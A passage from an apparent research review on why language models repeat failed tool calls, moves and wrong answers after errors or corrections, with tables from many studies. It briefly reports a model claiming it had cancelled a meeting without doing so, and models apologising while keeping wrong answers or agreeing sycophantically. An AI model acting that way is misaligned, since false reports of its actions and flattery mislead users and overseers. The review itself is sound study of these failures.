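The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. The failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct one, so the record favoured the failed call in particular, not just any similar text.

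The error message itself did not help with tool calls, where the meaning term was positive in all six models, ranging from 2.2 to 4.0 nats. Gumaan suggests that this is because an error message has to repeat the names of the tool and the faulty argument. That would fit Yan and colleagues' finding that even partly matching text strengthens the link between two tokens. Length explained a small part of the term, which fell from 2.84 to 2.43 nats when Gumaan padded the neutral reply to the length of the error message.

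Python's error messages pushed the models away from the broken program, but only slightly. In program repair, the copying term was typically about 61 times as large as the meaning term, compared with six times for tool calls. G was again close to −1 nat per token. Since the programs were several times longer than the tool calls, this suggests that the total effect grows roughly in proportion to the length of the failed text.

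The type of error changed the size of the effect more than its direction. Renamed arguments, the closest match to `skip_blank`, became 6 to 19 nats more likely, depending on the model. Attempts to write to a read-only file became 30 to 52 nats more likely. The change was too small to distinguish from zero for only one combination of error and model, an argument of the wrong type in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

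### Changing what the record contains

If the text of the failed call causes the repetition, rewording the error message should have little effect and removing the call should have a large one. Gumaan tested this by rewriting the record and measuring the log-probability of the same failed call again. The table gives the change in nats relative to the standard record. Positive numbers mean repetition became more likely.

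| Change to the record | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message cut to the name of its category | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +1.31 | +0.10 |
| Failed step moved further back in the context | −0.94 | −0.82 |
| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.06 | +3.61 |
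| The same call fails three times | +3.29 | +4.78 |
| A different wrong call fails instead | −15.71 | −11.71 |
| A short description replaces the call | −21.68 | −11.05 |
| Only a note that attempt 1 failed | −24.23 | −13.01 |

The longer error message made no measurable difference, even though it named the argument the model should have used. The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect either. Gumaan advises against quoting the failed call in error messages, based on an average rise of 0.71 nats. But nearly all of that rise came from SmolLM2-135M, and the result for Qwen2.5-0.5B was indistinguishable from zero.

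A second failure of the same call added more than three nats, and a third added much less. Xu and colleagues found the same self-reinforcement in repeated sentences, but here it occurred even though an error message followed each copy of the call.

To check whether any failure makes every plausible mistake more likely, Gumaan recorded the failure of one wrong call and scored a different wrong call that had never appeared in the context. The scored call was about 14 nats less likely, on average, than when its own failure was recorded. It was still about five nats more likely than before any failure, probably because both calls were broken versions of the same correct call and shared most of their text.

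The harness generated the short description, a line naming the failed tool and the kind of error. Across all six models, this line removed 76 percent of the inversion, from 56 percent for Llama-3.2-1B to 91 percent for SmolLM2-135M. The bare note did slightly better in the two models Gumaan tested it on, bringing the failed call's log-probability to within a nat of its original value. Good wording therefore can't explain the improvement, although a model may need the diagnosis to work out what to write instead.

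### When the model makes its own mistakes

All these measurements used failures that Gumaan had constructed. He also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own calls on 24 tasks in the simulated office. It used greedy decoding and had up to six steps per task.

He compared six harnesses. The standard one kept every failed call and its error message. The second added an instruction not to repeat failed calls, the third replaced them with a description, and the fourth deleted them so that the model tried again from the earlier context. The fifth kept the standard record but, during decoding, blocked any token that would complete a call that had already failed. The sixth combined this block with the description.

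In the table, an exact repeat is a failed action identical to one that had already failed in the same run. A loop is a run that reached the step limit after repeating an action.

| Harness | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Standard record with instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description in place of the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
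| Failed step deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Standard record with ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description with ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step did worst, although starting afresh is common advice when a context is full of errors. Deletion restored the context in which the model had just failed, so greedy decoding produced the same call again. A repeat rate of 80 percent is about as high as this test allows, because only the last four of five identical failures are repeats. Gumaan limits the conclusion to greedy decoding and, in a weaker form, to low temperatures.

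These repeats are clear cases of re-derivation, because the earlier call was no longer there to copy. The same thing happened with a different harness, in a task where the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result to a file. It did the conversion, then tried to save `str(54.6806)`, which the harness could not parse. With the standard record, it wrote the same faulty call five times. It also did so when a description had replaced the call, so it could not have copied the failed text.

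The ban cut exact repeats from 31 percent to 8 percent, but the number of solved tasks stayed at 10 of 24. In the conversion task, the ban stopped the model from repeating the identical call, so it kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The model also wrote prose instead of the call the harness needed in 18 percent of its actions. For example, it announced that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

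The instruction had nearly the opposite result. The model solved 14 tasks instead of 10 and used fewer tokens, but the drop in repetition was too uncertain to count as an effect. In one passage, Gumaan writes that the instruction increased repetition and that the description raised task success, but his table shows a decrease in both. He does not explain why the model solved more tasks with the instruction. Because the experiment used only 24 tasks and one model, it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from that improvement.

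The two parts of the study seem to conflict. When Gumaan constructed the failures, recording them made the model more likely to repeat them. When the model made its own mistakes, it repeated 31 percent of them with the record and 80 percent without it.

### Likely and unlikely mistakes

Two months later, Gumaan (2026) reported a probable explanation in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, after repeating the measurements with Connect Four, Othello and the puzzle game Sokoban. He first ran 100 of the original tool calls through the new software and got the same G of −23.92 for SmolLM2-135M. He then tested eight models, the original six and two more of up to 1.7 billion parameters, on moves that failed because they were illegal or lost the game.

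The earlier result mostly held for moves made by altering a correct one. G averaged −1.38 nats per token, and nearly all of that came from the copying term. But the effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and in Llama-3.2-1B the record made failed moves less likely. Losing moves showed no clear effect on average.

Gumaan also tested each model on mistakes it was inclined to make. He had the model score every possible move, and used the highest-ranked failing move if it was among the model's top three. On these moves G was +1.34 nats per token, so the record did reduce the chance of repetition.

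What mattered was how likely the move had been beforehand. The next table gives the share of moves that greedy decoding would write.

| Probability of the move before the attempt | Before the attempt | After the standard record | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

The record pulled the probabilities of both kinds of move towards a middle level. If one move had started one nat per token ahead of another, its lead shrank to about 0.18 nats. A neutral reply had almost the same effect, leaving 0.24 nats, while a description that omitted the move left 0.75. Writing the move into the context therefore weakened the model's earlier preference, whether or not the move had failed.

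Gumaan had not planned this analysis. Part of the pattern arises because corrective gain is measured from the starting probability, so moves that start with a higher probability can fall further. This does not explain why the description preserved so much more of the model's preference than the other two records did.

The result changes what can be concluded from the tool-calling study. Greedy decoding would not have written any of the study's constructed calls before the failure, so they resemble the first row of the table. The study shows that a record can introduce an error that the model would not otherwise have made. It is a poor guide to what happens after a model's own mistake, though Gumaan has not repeated the comparison with tool calls. `skip_blank` belongs in the second row if it was a likely choice from the start. In that case, the correction should make it less likely but could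 still leave it as the most probable continuation.

Two of the small models also played complete games, in which all failures were their own. On average, 72 percent of their failed moves were exact repeats with the standard record, compared with 94 percent when the harness deleted each failure. The difference came entirely from Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose rate rose from 1 to 98 percent in Othello and from 52 to 90 percent in Sokoban. Its rate in Connect Four was the same either way, and SmolLM2-360M's rate was about the same either way in all three games. Because 81 percent of the two models' moves were rejected, the averages are weak evidence about competent players.

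The games study also followed one model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, through five stages of training, from the base model, which only continues text, to the finished assistant. The base model already shifted towards repeating failed moves, by half a nat per token. Most of that shift disappeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. By then the copying term was no longer positive, but the meaning term had grown to 0.35 nats towards repetition. The improvement came from weaker copying, and the error message had no more effect than before.

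### Larger models

The largest model in either study had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. The original study gives some sign that the effect weakens with size. In the SmolLM2 family, G per token went from −1.21 in the smallest model to −0.71 in the largest. Gumaan tested only one of the four families, SmolLM2, at more than one size, though he describes the trend as holding within every family.

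A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this figure mainly to warn against using it. When he left out one model at a time, the crossing point ranged from 20 to 79 billion. He planned to test a 7-billion-parameter model for the games study but lacked the computing power.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) covered the missing range by testing 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on simulated tool calls. They computed corrective gain (G) for all but the two Gemma 4 models, whose message format did not suit the calculation. G was positive this time, averaging +0.45 nats per token in the group of smaller models and +0.52 in the larger group. A record of the failure usually made the failed call less likely, but in about 12 percent of cases it made the call more likely.

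The change of sign could be due to the larger size of the models or to the plausibility of the failed calls. Many of the calls that Woo and colleagues tested were sensible but had met a temporary fault or been refused access. A model would presumably have been likely to write such calls in the first place, and in the games study even the small models had a positive G for likely moves. Telling the two explanations apart would require running Gumaan's broken calls on the larger models.

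Most of the models in this test repeated calls too rarely. After a temporary fault, when the right action was to try the same call again, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37 percent of cases. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the call 98 percent of the time after a temporary fault, but it also almost never stopped when the error was permanent.

Llama-3.1-8B also responded to repeated failures in the opposite way to Gumaan's models, stopping more often when its context contained more of them. In one test, Woo and colleagues replaced the failed exchange with a note in the user's message that described the error. The model did not stop in any of 60 cases, even when they added "Do not call any tool again." With two of its own failed exchanges in the context, it stopped in 41 of 60 cases, and with three, it stopped in 58.

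Recent commercial models still repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash often repeated a call that had failed or returned nothing. When it decided on one step at a time, it repeated a call in 30 to 45 percent of tasks on two sets of questions. *SCOPER* (2026), which tests models, including GPT-6 Astra, as controllers of embodied agents, found at least three identical calls in a row in about a third of failed episodes. With ground-truth verification added, the figure was still 22 to 26 percent.

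These counts don't show whether a model copied its earlier failure or derived it again, because the researchers did not compare the same call with and without that failure in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a wrong answer in the context can mislead a capable model. Faulty solutions in the context made reasoning models more likely to produce errors with a similar structure, even when the solutions were explicitly marked as wrong.

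## Experiments that edit the model's earlier answers

Gumaan edited the conversation histories of small models, mainly to compute corrective gain for a single failed call. Other researchers have scored complete answers, mostly from larger models. They keep the question the same and edit the assistant's earlier replies by planting an error, correcting one, replacing one with something neutral, or deleting the whole reply.

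An improvement after deleting a reply is harder to interpret than a decline after inserting an error, because deletion removes the rest of the reply along with the error and shortens the context.

### Errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. The task needs no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. These models answered without thinking mode.

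The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. This could have been because the context was getting longer, or because it contained more of their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with the same number of turns but different shares of wrong totals, and compared accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier total was right, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the earlier totals rose. This second effect is self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors (or, as here, errors that appear to be its own). Greater size largely removed the effect of length, but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were almost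 perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors.

The scoring allows for inherited errors. Suppose the true total after turn 99 is 214, the planted history shows 260, and the next word is worth −31. A reply of 229 counts as correct because the model changed the total by the right amount. The errors at turn 100 are therefore new mistakes, made more likely by the planted ones. Verbatim copying can't explain this, because the right total changes every turn and there is no single wrong answer to repeat.

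To see whether something similar happens in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of language model agents. They estimated that 20 to 48 percent of these failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, and an agent could also do that by deriving the same mistake again each time.

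### The inferred-role explanation

If the model isn't copying a particular answer, it must be picking up something more general from its history. The inferred-role explanation is that it picks up what kind of assistant is speaking. In *Do not yell at the language model*, an opinion piece that reports no experiment, Goedecke argues that a visible mistake pushes a model away from the "competent assistant" and towards the "incompetent assistant". Sinha and colleagues suggest much the same when they discuss their results, describing self-conditioning as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors" and citing studies in which larger models' personalities shifted more over a conversation.

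The explanation fits the running-sum results well. It accounts for new errors that match none of the old ones. It also accounts for why increasing model size didn't help, since a larger model should be better at recognising what sort of text it is continuing.

However, a model could behave like this without inferring anything about an assistant. A long history of running sums is also a list of worked examples, and if half the totals don't follow from the words, the model might learn a looser relation between words and totals. Errors also leave the model with two totals to work from, the last one in the history and the one it would get by adding up all the words again, and it could confuse them.

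One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether one kind of mistake leads to others, as it should if the model has taken on the role of a careless assistant. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question the same and varied what LLaMA-3.1 had done in the previous turn. Refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) carried over strongly to the next answer, so a model may well continue in the manner of its earlier replies. But hallucination carried over only weakly, meaning that inventing one fact did not make the model much more likely to invent another.

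Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several kinds of error separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to copy a code, add two numbers, say whether the code had appeared before, and write a counter that went up by one each time. Without added text, the model never got the counter wrong. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs and was wrong in 5,072 of 8,000 lines on one of two machines. On that machine, the error rate for copying and adding was 0.58 percent with the block and 0.77 percent without it.

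A history full of wrong counters did not make the model noticeably worse at the rest of the task, which is some evidence against the idea that it adopts the general role of a careless assistant. But Serval did not design the comparison to test this, and the results are uncertain enough to allow for an increase in other errors of about 20 percent on one machine and 60 percent on the other. A counter that rises by one each time also looks like competent work, even when it is a few records behind, so the history may not have suggested a careless assistant.

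In another test, Serval changed one counter in the model's history to ten more than its true value. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 returned to the right number, usually at the next step. The model had been told to carry the counter forward, so it was arguably following instructions, and its later lines would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. Inheriting a wrong value is therefore a separate problem from self-conditioning, and simpler to explain.

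Serval also checked whether earlier errors explained the model's decline over a long run. Mistakes about whether a code had appeared before became more common after step 200, even in runs with no earlier error of any kind. On one machine, they rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The numbers are small, but they suggest that self-conditioning is only part of the reason for the decline.

The idea that the model infers a role from its earlier answers and keeps playing it remains plausible for how it responds, such as whether it refuses or agrees. For ordinary mistakes, the evidence doesn't distinguish this from the model learning from its wrong answers as examples. A more direct test would keep the wrong totals in the running sum but attribute them to someone else, such as another user. If accuracy at turn 100 recovered, the assistant's apparent character would have to be part of the explanation.

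### Wrong answers to the same question

After a correction in a chat, the model usually faces the same question again and can copy its earlier answer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested this without the correction. The user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer planted by the researchers, and the user asks again. In another version, the user suggests the wrong answer. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38 percent of their performance on problems about shapes and 40 percent on programming problems.

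Some of the planted answers were ones the models would never have given. When a model had solved a shape problem in every attempt, the researchers planted a random whole number between 0 and 100, and these errors could still mislead it. Re-derivation can't explain these failures. They resemble the result in Gumaan's games study, where recording an unlikely move sometimes made it the model's top choice.

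When Nam and colleagues increased the number of planted mistakes from one to five, performance fell by at least another 14 percent. They tested this on three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for larger ones.

Models also stuck to correct answers. The researchers rewrote correct programs to use a different method, for example recursion instead of dynamic programming. With such a program in the context, models tended to use its method and tried fewer alternatives. This part covered only five problems, but the result fits what the circuit studies would predict, since an induction head promotes earlier text whether or not it is correct.

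### Clues that arrive one at a time

Models can also get stuck on an early answer that no experimenter inserted. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split ordinary test problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will give three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight of the 20 snowballs Jay makes each hour melt.

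All 15 models did worse when they received the problem in pieces than when they received it all at once. Average performance fell from 90 to 65 percent according to the introduction, while the abstract reports an average drop of 39 percent. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the results varied much more from one run to the next. Laban and colleagues found that the models answered too early, made assumptions about missing details and then relied too heavily on their wrong answers. A conversation in pieces differs from a single message in several ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much harm the earlier answers did.

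Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, applied the design to video and then edited the model's replies. The model receives 24 frames from a video and a question such as "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" It also gets two to seven clues, for example that the object collides with something blue. The frames stay in the context, so the model can always check a guess against them.

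The researchers gave 18 models the same clues as a paragraph, as a list, or one per turn in a conversation. Every model lost accuracy in conversation. The models kept 97.0 percent of their paragraph accuracy with the list and 75.2 percent in conversation. In absolute terms, average accuracy was 50.0 percent with the list and 39.3 percent in conversation.

Suresh and colleagues edited the model's earlier replies in recorded conversations and regenerated the last answer to find out how much those replies contributed. The table shows percent accuracy on 3,218 questions.

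| Model | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Each reply replaced by "Noted." | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 |

Deleting the replies helped all six models. Deletion also moves the remaining text closer together, so the researchers tried masking, which hides the replies from the model but keeps every other token in its original position. Masking gained between 2.2 and 12.6 points in the five open models. Repeating the question and all the clues in the last message, with the replies still in place, also gained between 1.6 and 11.7 points, so the replies weren't the whole problem.

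Kimi-VL-A3B did badly when its earlier answers were replaced with "Noted.", because it copied the word from those turns. Its final answer was "Noted." in 2,126 of the 3,218 conversations, though the word answered none of the questions.

On a smaller set of 150 questions, Suresh and colleagues tested which features of a planted reply lowered accuracy. Vague analysis without an answer made no clear difference compared with "Noted." A false description of the video, followed by a promise to wait before answering, lowered accuracy in InternVL3.5-8B but not in Qwen3-VL-8B or GPT-4.1. An explicit wrong answer cut accuracy from 44.0 to 19.3 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 42.0 to 19.3 percent in InternVL3.5-8B, with a smaller and less certain fall in GPT-4.1. If a visible mistake were enough to make a model act like a poor assistant, the false descriptions should have lowered accuracy more, although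 the promise to wait may have offset some of their effect.

In the recorded conversations, Suresh and colleagues picked out the turns in which a new clue ruled out a model's previous answer. The 14 open models repeated that answer in 29 to 65 percent of these cases, and the four commercial models in 15 to 29 percent. On average across the 18 models, the chance of dropping a wrong answer in the next turn was 61.5 percent after the model had given it once and 23.5 percent after the model had given it four or more times in a row. This difference suggests self-reinforcement, but the editing experiments are better evidence of cause because the longer runs probably also contain more of the hard questions.

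The earlier replies seem to do harm partly by making the model rely less on the video, which could have corrected them. The researchers greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events and compared this with greying out the same number of other frames. When all the clues were in one paragraph, greying out the relevant frames lowered scores by 15.0 points more than greying out the others, on average across seven models. In conversation, the difference was only 5.7 points. Deleting the replies brought it back up to 13.7.

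### Correcting the model or hiding its answers

Suresh and colleagues also had the user object just before the final clue if the model had given a wrong answer earlier. The user named the answer, said it was incorrect and asked the model to revise it using all the clues. The next table compares accuracy after this correction with accuracy when the researchers removed the model's earlier replies and the user didn't object. The first three models in the table answered 150 questions and LLaVA-Video-7B answered 100.

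| Model | No correction | User corrects the answer | Earlier replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 28.7% | 40.0% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 15.0% | 16.0% | 37.0% |

The correction clearly helped only InternVL3.5-8B. LLaVA-Video-7B gained 1.0 point from the correction and 22.0 points from masking the replies. The 22.0-point gain probably overstates how much masking usually helps that model, since masking gave it only 2.2 points on the full set of 3,218 questions.

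For the other three models, removing the replies worked about as well as correcting them, even though a correction adds information that removal doesn't and requires someone to know that the answer is wrong. The corrections may have been less effective because they repeated the wrong answer.

Telling the model to "ignore your earlier answers" didn't help either. In 300 conversations with Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell from 58.0 to 54.7 percent when this instruction was added. The earlier answers were still in the context, and the instruction gave the model no new reason to think that any of them was wrong.

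### Replaying an answer protects it

An earlier answer can also be right, and then its pull on the next answer is useful. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) measured the pull of both right and wrong earlier answers in Qwen3.5-27B. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning and its thinking mode off. Ni recorded its answers, then asked again with the added note "Another participant says the answer is", followed by a letter. In some versions, the model's recorded reasoning and answer came before the note as its previous turn. In others, the same text appeared as another participant's solution.

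The results below come from questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. They show how often a wrong note made the model abandon a right answer, and how often a correct note made it fix a wrong answer.

| What came before the note | Right answers lost after a wrong note | Wrong answers fixed by a correct note | Wrong answers fixed by a correct note with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
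| Nothing | 27.6% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| The model's reasoning and answer, as its own turn | 1.9% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| The same text, as another participant's solution | 1.0% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| The model's answer only, as its own turn | 8.4% | 43.9% | 89.7% |

The model was more likely to keep an answer, right or wrong, when that answer was replayed to it. It accepted four in five correct notes when nothing preceded them, but fewer than a quarter when it could see its own wrong reasoning. Some of this gap would exist without any note, because the model was also less likely to change its answer spontaneously when it could see the old one. After adjusting for that, the replay still reduced corrections by 40 percentage points.

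An explanation made a large difference in Ni's experiment. Without a reason, even a note that named the right answer usually failed. A user who says only that `load_table` has no argument called `skip_blank` gives neither a reason nor the right answer. But the note in the experiment came from "another participant", and in a separate test Ni found that notes had more effect when they came from a professor or the session's organiser. A user's objection might therefore have more effect than these figures suggest.

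When the answer was right, it mattered little whose it appeared to be. Replaying it as the model's own turn reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 22.3 points, and presenting it as someone else's reduced it by 22.2. The attribution may matter more for wrong answers. A bare correct note fixed 23.3 percent of them when they appeared as the model's own and 44.8 percent when they appeared as another participant's. But the uncertainty is large. After Ni subtracted the changes that happened without a note, the two versions had reduced corrections by 40 and 32 points, with ranges that overlapped almost entirely.

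This result counts against any account in which a model defends an answer because it is its own, since most of the protection came from having a worked solution in the context. The result also suggests that the inferred role isn't needed to explain why a model keeps a particular answer, though Ni did not test whether errors on one question cause errors on the next.

### When removing earlier answers does harm

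Deleting old answers doesn't always help. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested three multimodal models in conversations where the model had to apply an earlier question to new material. Neutralizing the earlier answers gave inconsistent results and lowered accuracy for two of the three. Restating the question worked much better, raising Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 81.8 to 95.2 percent.

This seems to contradict the video study, where deleting earlier answers helped all six models. One likely reason is that old answers are more useful in some tasks than in others. In the video study, an early answer was a guess from incomplete clues, and the clues stayed in the user's messages. When a model has to work out which earlier question still applies, its previous answers may help.

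An error can also exist outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning used planted histories without an environment, so they couldn't separate the record of an error from the state of the world. If an agent has saved the wrong figures to a file, deleting that step from its history leaves the figures in the file and removes the agent's only record of how they got there.

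### Does thinking remove the effect?

The studies disagree most about thinking mode. Sinha and colleagues found that thinking eliminated self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every total in the history was wrong.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. First, the thinking models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task and may make them less likely to simply continue the context in the most probable way. Second, the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh. The researchers also read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier totals.

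Writing out reasoning does not by itself stop a model from conditioning on errors in its history. Gemma3 models that were prompted to reason step by step, but not specially trained to, still did so. The researchers had to include reasoning in those histories, because when earlier turns showed only answers, the models copied that format and stopped reasoning, despite their instructions. Ni's model also wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each answer and still kept its wrong answers.

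Other studies found losses in models that do reason before answering. In the video study, o3 and Grok-4.3 ran with reasoning on and lost 6.3 and 8.0 points in conversation, compared with an average loss of 21.8. These were the smallest losses of all 18 models, but both were clearly above zero. GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, lost 19.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use up to 2,048 thinking tokens, was among the models that got worse when Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers, and it also did worse in conversation in Laban and colleagues' study. The misled models in *Contextual Drag* were reasoning models too.

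Some of this conflict may be only apparent. The losses in the video study include the effects of both splitting the question across turns and the model's own replies, and the comparison of edited replies covered six models but not o3. About two-thirds of o3's loss came from one of the five tasks, which asked when an action started and ended. The more specific test, with greyed-out frames, showed that o3's replies made it rely less on the video, but only slightly. When the researchers deleted the replies, the difference between relevant and other frames rose by 3.3 points for o3, compared with 17.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

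The tasks also differ in how easily a model can start over. In the running-sum task, the context still contains the dictionary and all the user's words, so a thinking model can compute the total without looking at its earlier answers. Nam and colleagues' planted answers may be harder to disregard because they answer the question the model is working on. A limit of 2,048 tokens also leaves the model less room to check them.

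Thinking probably weakens the effect of earlier errors a good deal, and may remove it when the model can recompute the answer from scratch. This conclusion is tentative because only Sinha and colleagues compared the same family of models with thinking on and off. o3 and GPT-5.4 differ in much more than their reasoning settings. Nobody has yet repeated Ni's replay experiment with thinking on, which would be the closest test of what happens after a user's correction.

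## Why an apology does not ensure a changed answer

When a user corrects a language model, it can acknowledge the error, identify what was wrong, and write a different answer that is correct. We usually expect a person who apologizes sincerely to do the other two as well. In a model's reply, these are separate stretches of text, and some are much easier to predict than others.

In the running example, the user has written that `load_table` has no argument called `skip_blank`. Replies to a sentence like that often open with agreement or an apology, so the model can write one without any information about `load_table`. Identifying the error is nearly as easy, because the model only has to restate the user's objection. To write working code, the model needs information that nobody in the conversation has supplied, such as the fact that `load_table` always keeps the empty rows and the program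 must remove them in a later step. If the training text included little about this function, the weights may not hold that information, and `skip_blank=True` may still be the most probable text in that position.

When a user's complaint is vague, such as "this doesn't work", a model can apologize just as easily even though the error is harder to identify.

### How models learn to apologize

*Chatbot apologies* (2025) observes that chatbots apologize often, sometimes with boilerplate that would fit any error. In one example, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an answer from another day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry. The conversation contained no earlier answer to check, so the complaint alone was enough to produce the apology.

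In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) measured how often an apology comes with a change of position. They had 14 models answer questions, challenged each answer with a scripted objection, and collected 32,340 replies. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59 percent of those kept the original claim. Replies without an apology kept it 68 percent of the time, so an apology was only a weak sign that the model had changed its position. Models apologized more often after strong objections such as "That's completely false" (42.4 percent) than after mild ones such as "I don't think that's quite right" (22.5 percent).

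The scripts included objections to both right and wrong answers, and about 96 percent of the first answers to factual questions were correct. When the model apologized on these questions but kept its claim, it was usually right to keep it and had nothing to apologize for. The study shows that a model can apologize without changing its position, but it doesn't show how often a model apologizes for a real error and then repeats it.

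An apology also does not ensure that a model will act differently. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), pairs of language model agents could apologize and pay each other compensation before their next move. Some apologies and payments came before mutual cooperation, but others came before both agents refused to cooperate again.

People often apologize in writing when someone corrects them, so a model could pick up the habit from its training text. Preference training may strengthen it. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of this training, in which

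new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Training could increase apologies more than corrections, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before training, half of a model's replies to an objection include an apology and 1 percent include working code. The reward model gives one point for each, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of both by e, or about 2.7. Apologies rise from 50 to 73 percent of replies, while working code rises from 1 to 2.7 percent. The gap would be wider if the reward model didn't distinguish working code from broken code.

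Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user had stated a false belief. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the average scores. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies to these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common.

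This evidence is about agreement with users who are wrong, but the user who objects to `skip_blank` is right. There is little evidence that preference training produces apologies in particular. The closest evidence is about which apologies people prefer. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) asked people to compare chatbot replies with different styles of apology. Participants favoured empathic apologies when the chatbot had made a biased assumption, but showed no clear preference when it had invented something. Every reply also included a resolution of the problem, so the study does not show whether people would reward an apology followed by the same mistake.

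### Ten rounds of good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail to fix their errors mainly because the corrections are poor, using feedback that few users could match. When one model, the solver, got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. It then explained what had gone wrong without revealing the answer, and software masked the answer if it appeared in the feedback anyway. The solver tried again with all its previous attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds.

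The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers ran both with and without extended thinking. The nine problem sets included competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and multiplication. For each set, they estimated a target accuracy, which a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback.

Every solver improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, and then levelled off below the target. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percent short of the target, and on the science questions they ended 3 to 8 percent short. Results on multiplication depended on how familiar the rules were. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model got above 20 percent when it had to apply the rules of base 16.

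After ten rounds of specific feedback, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3 percent of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. A user who explains what is wrong with `skip_blank` therefore has a better chance of getting working code than one who just rejects it.

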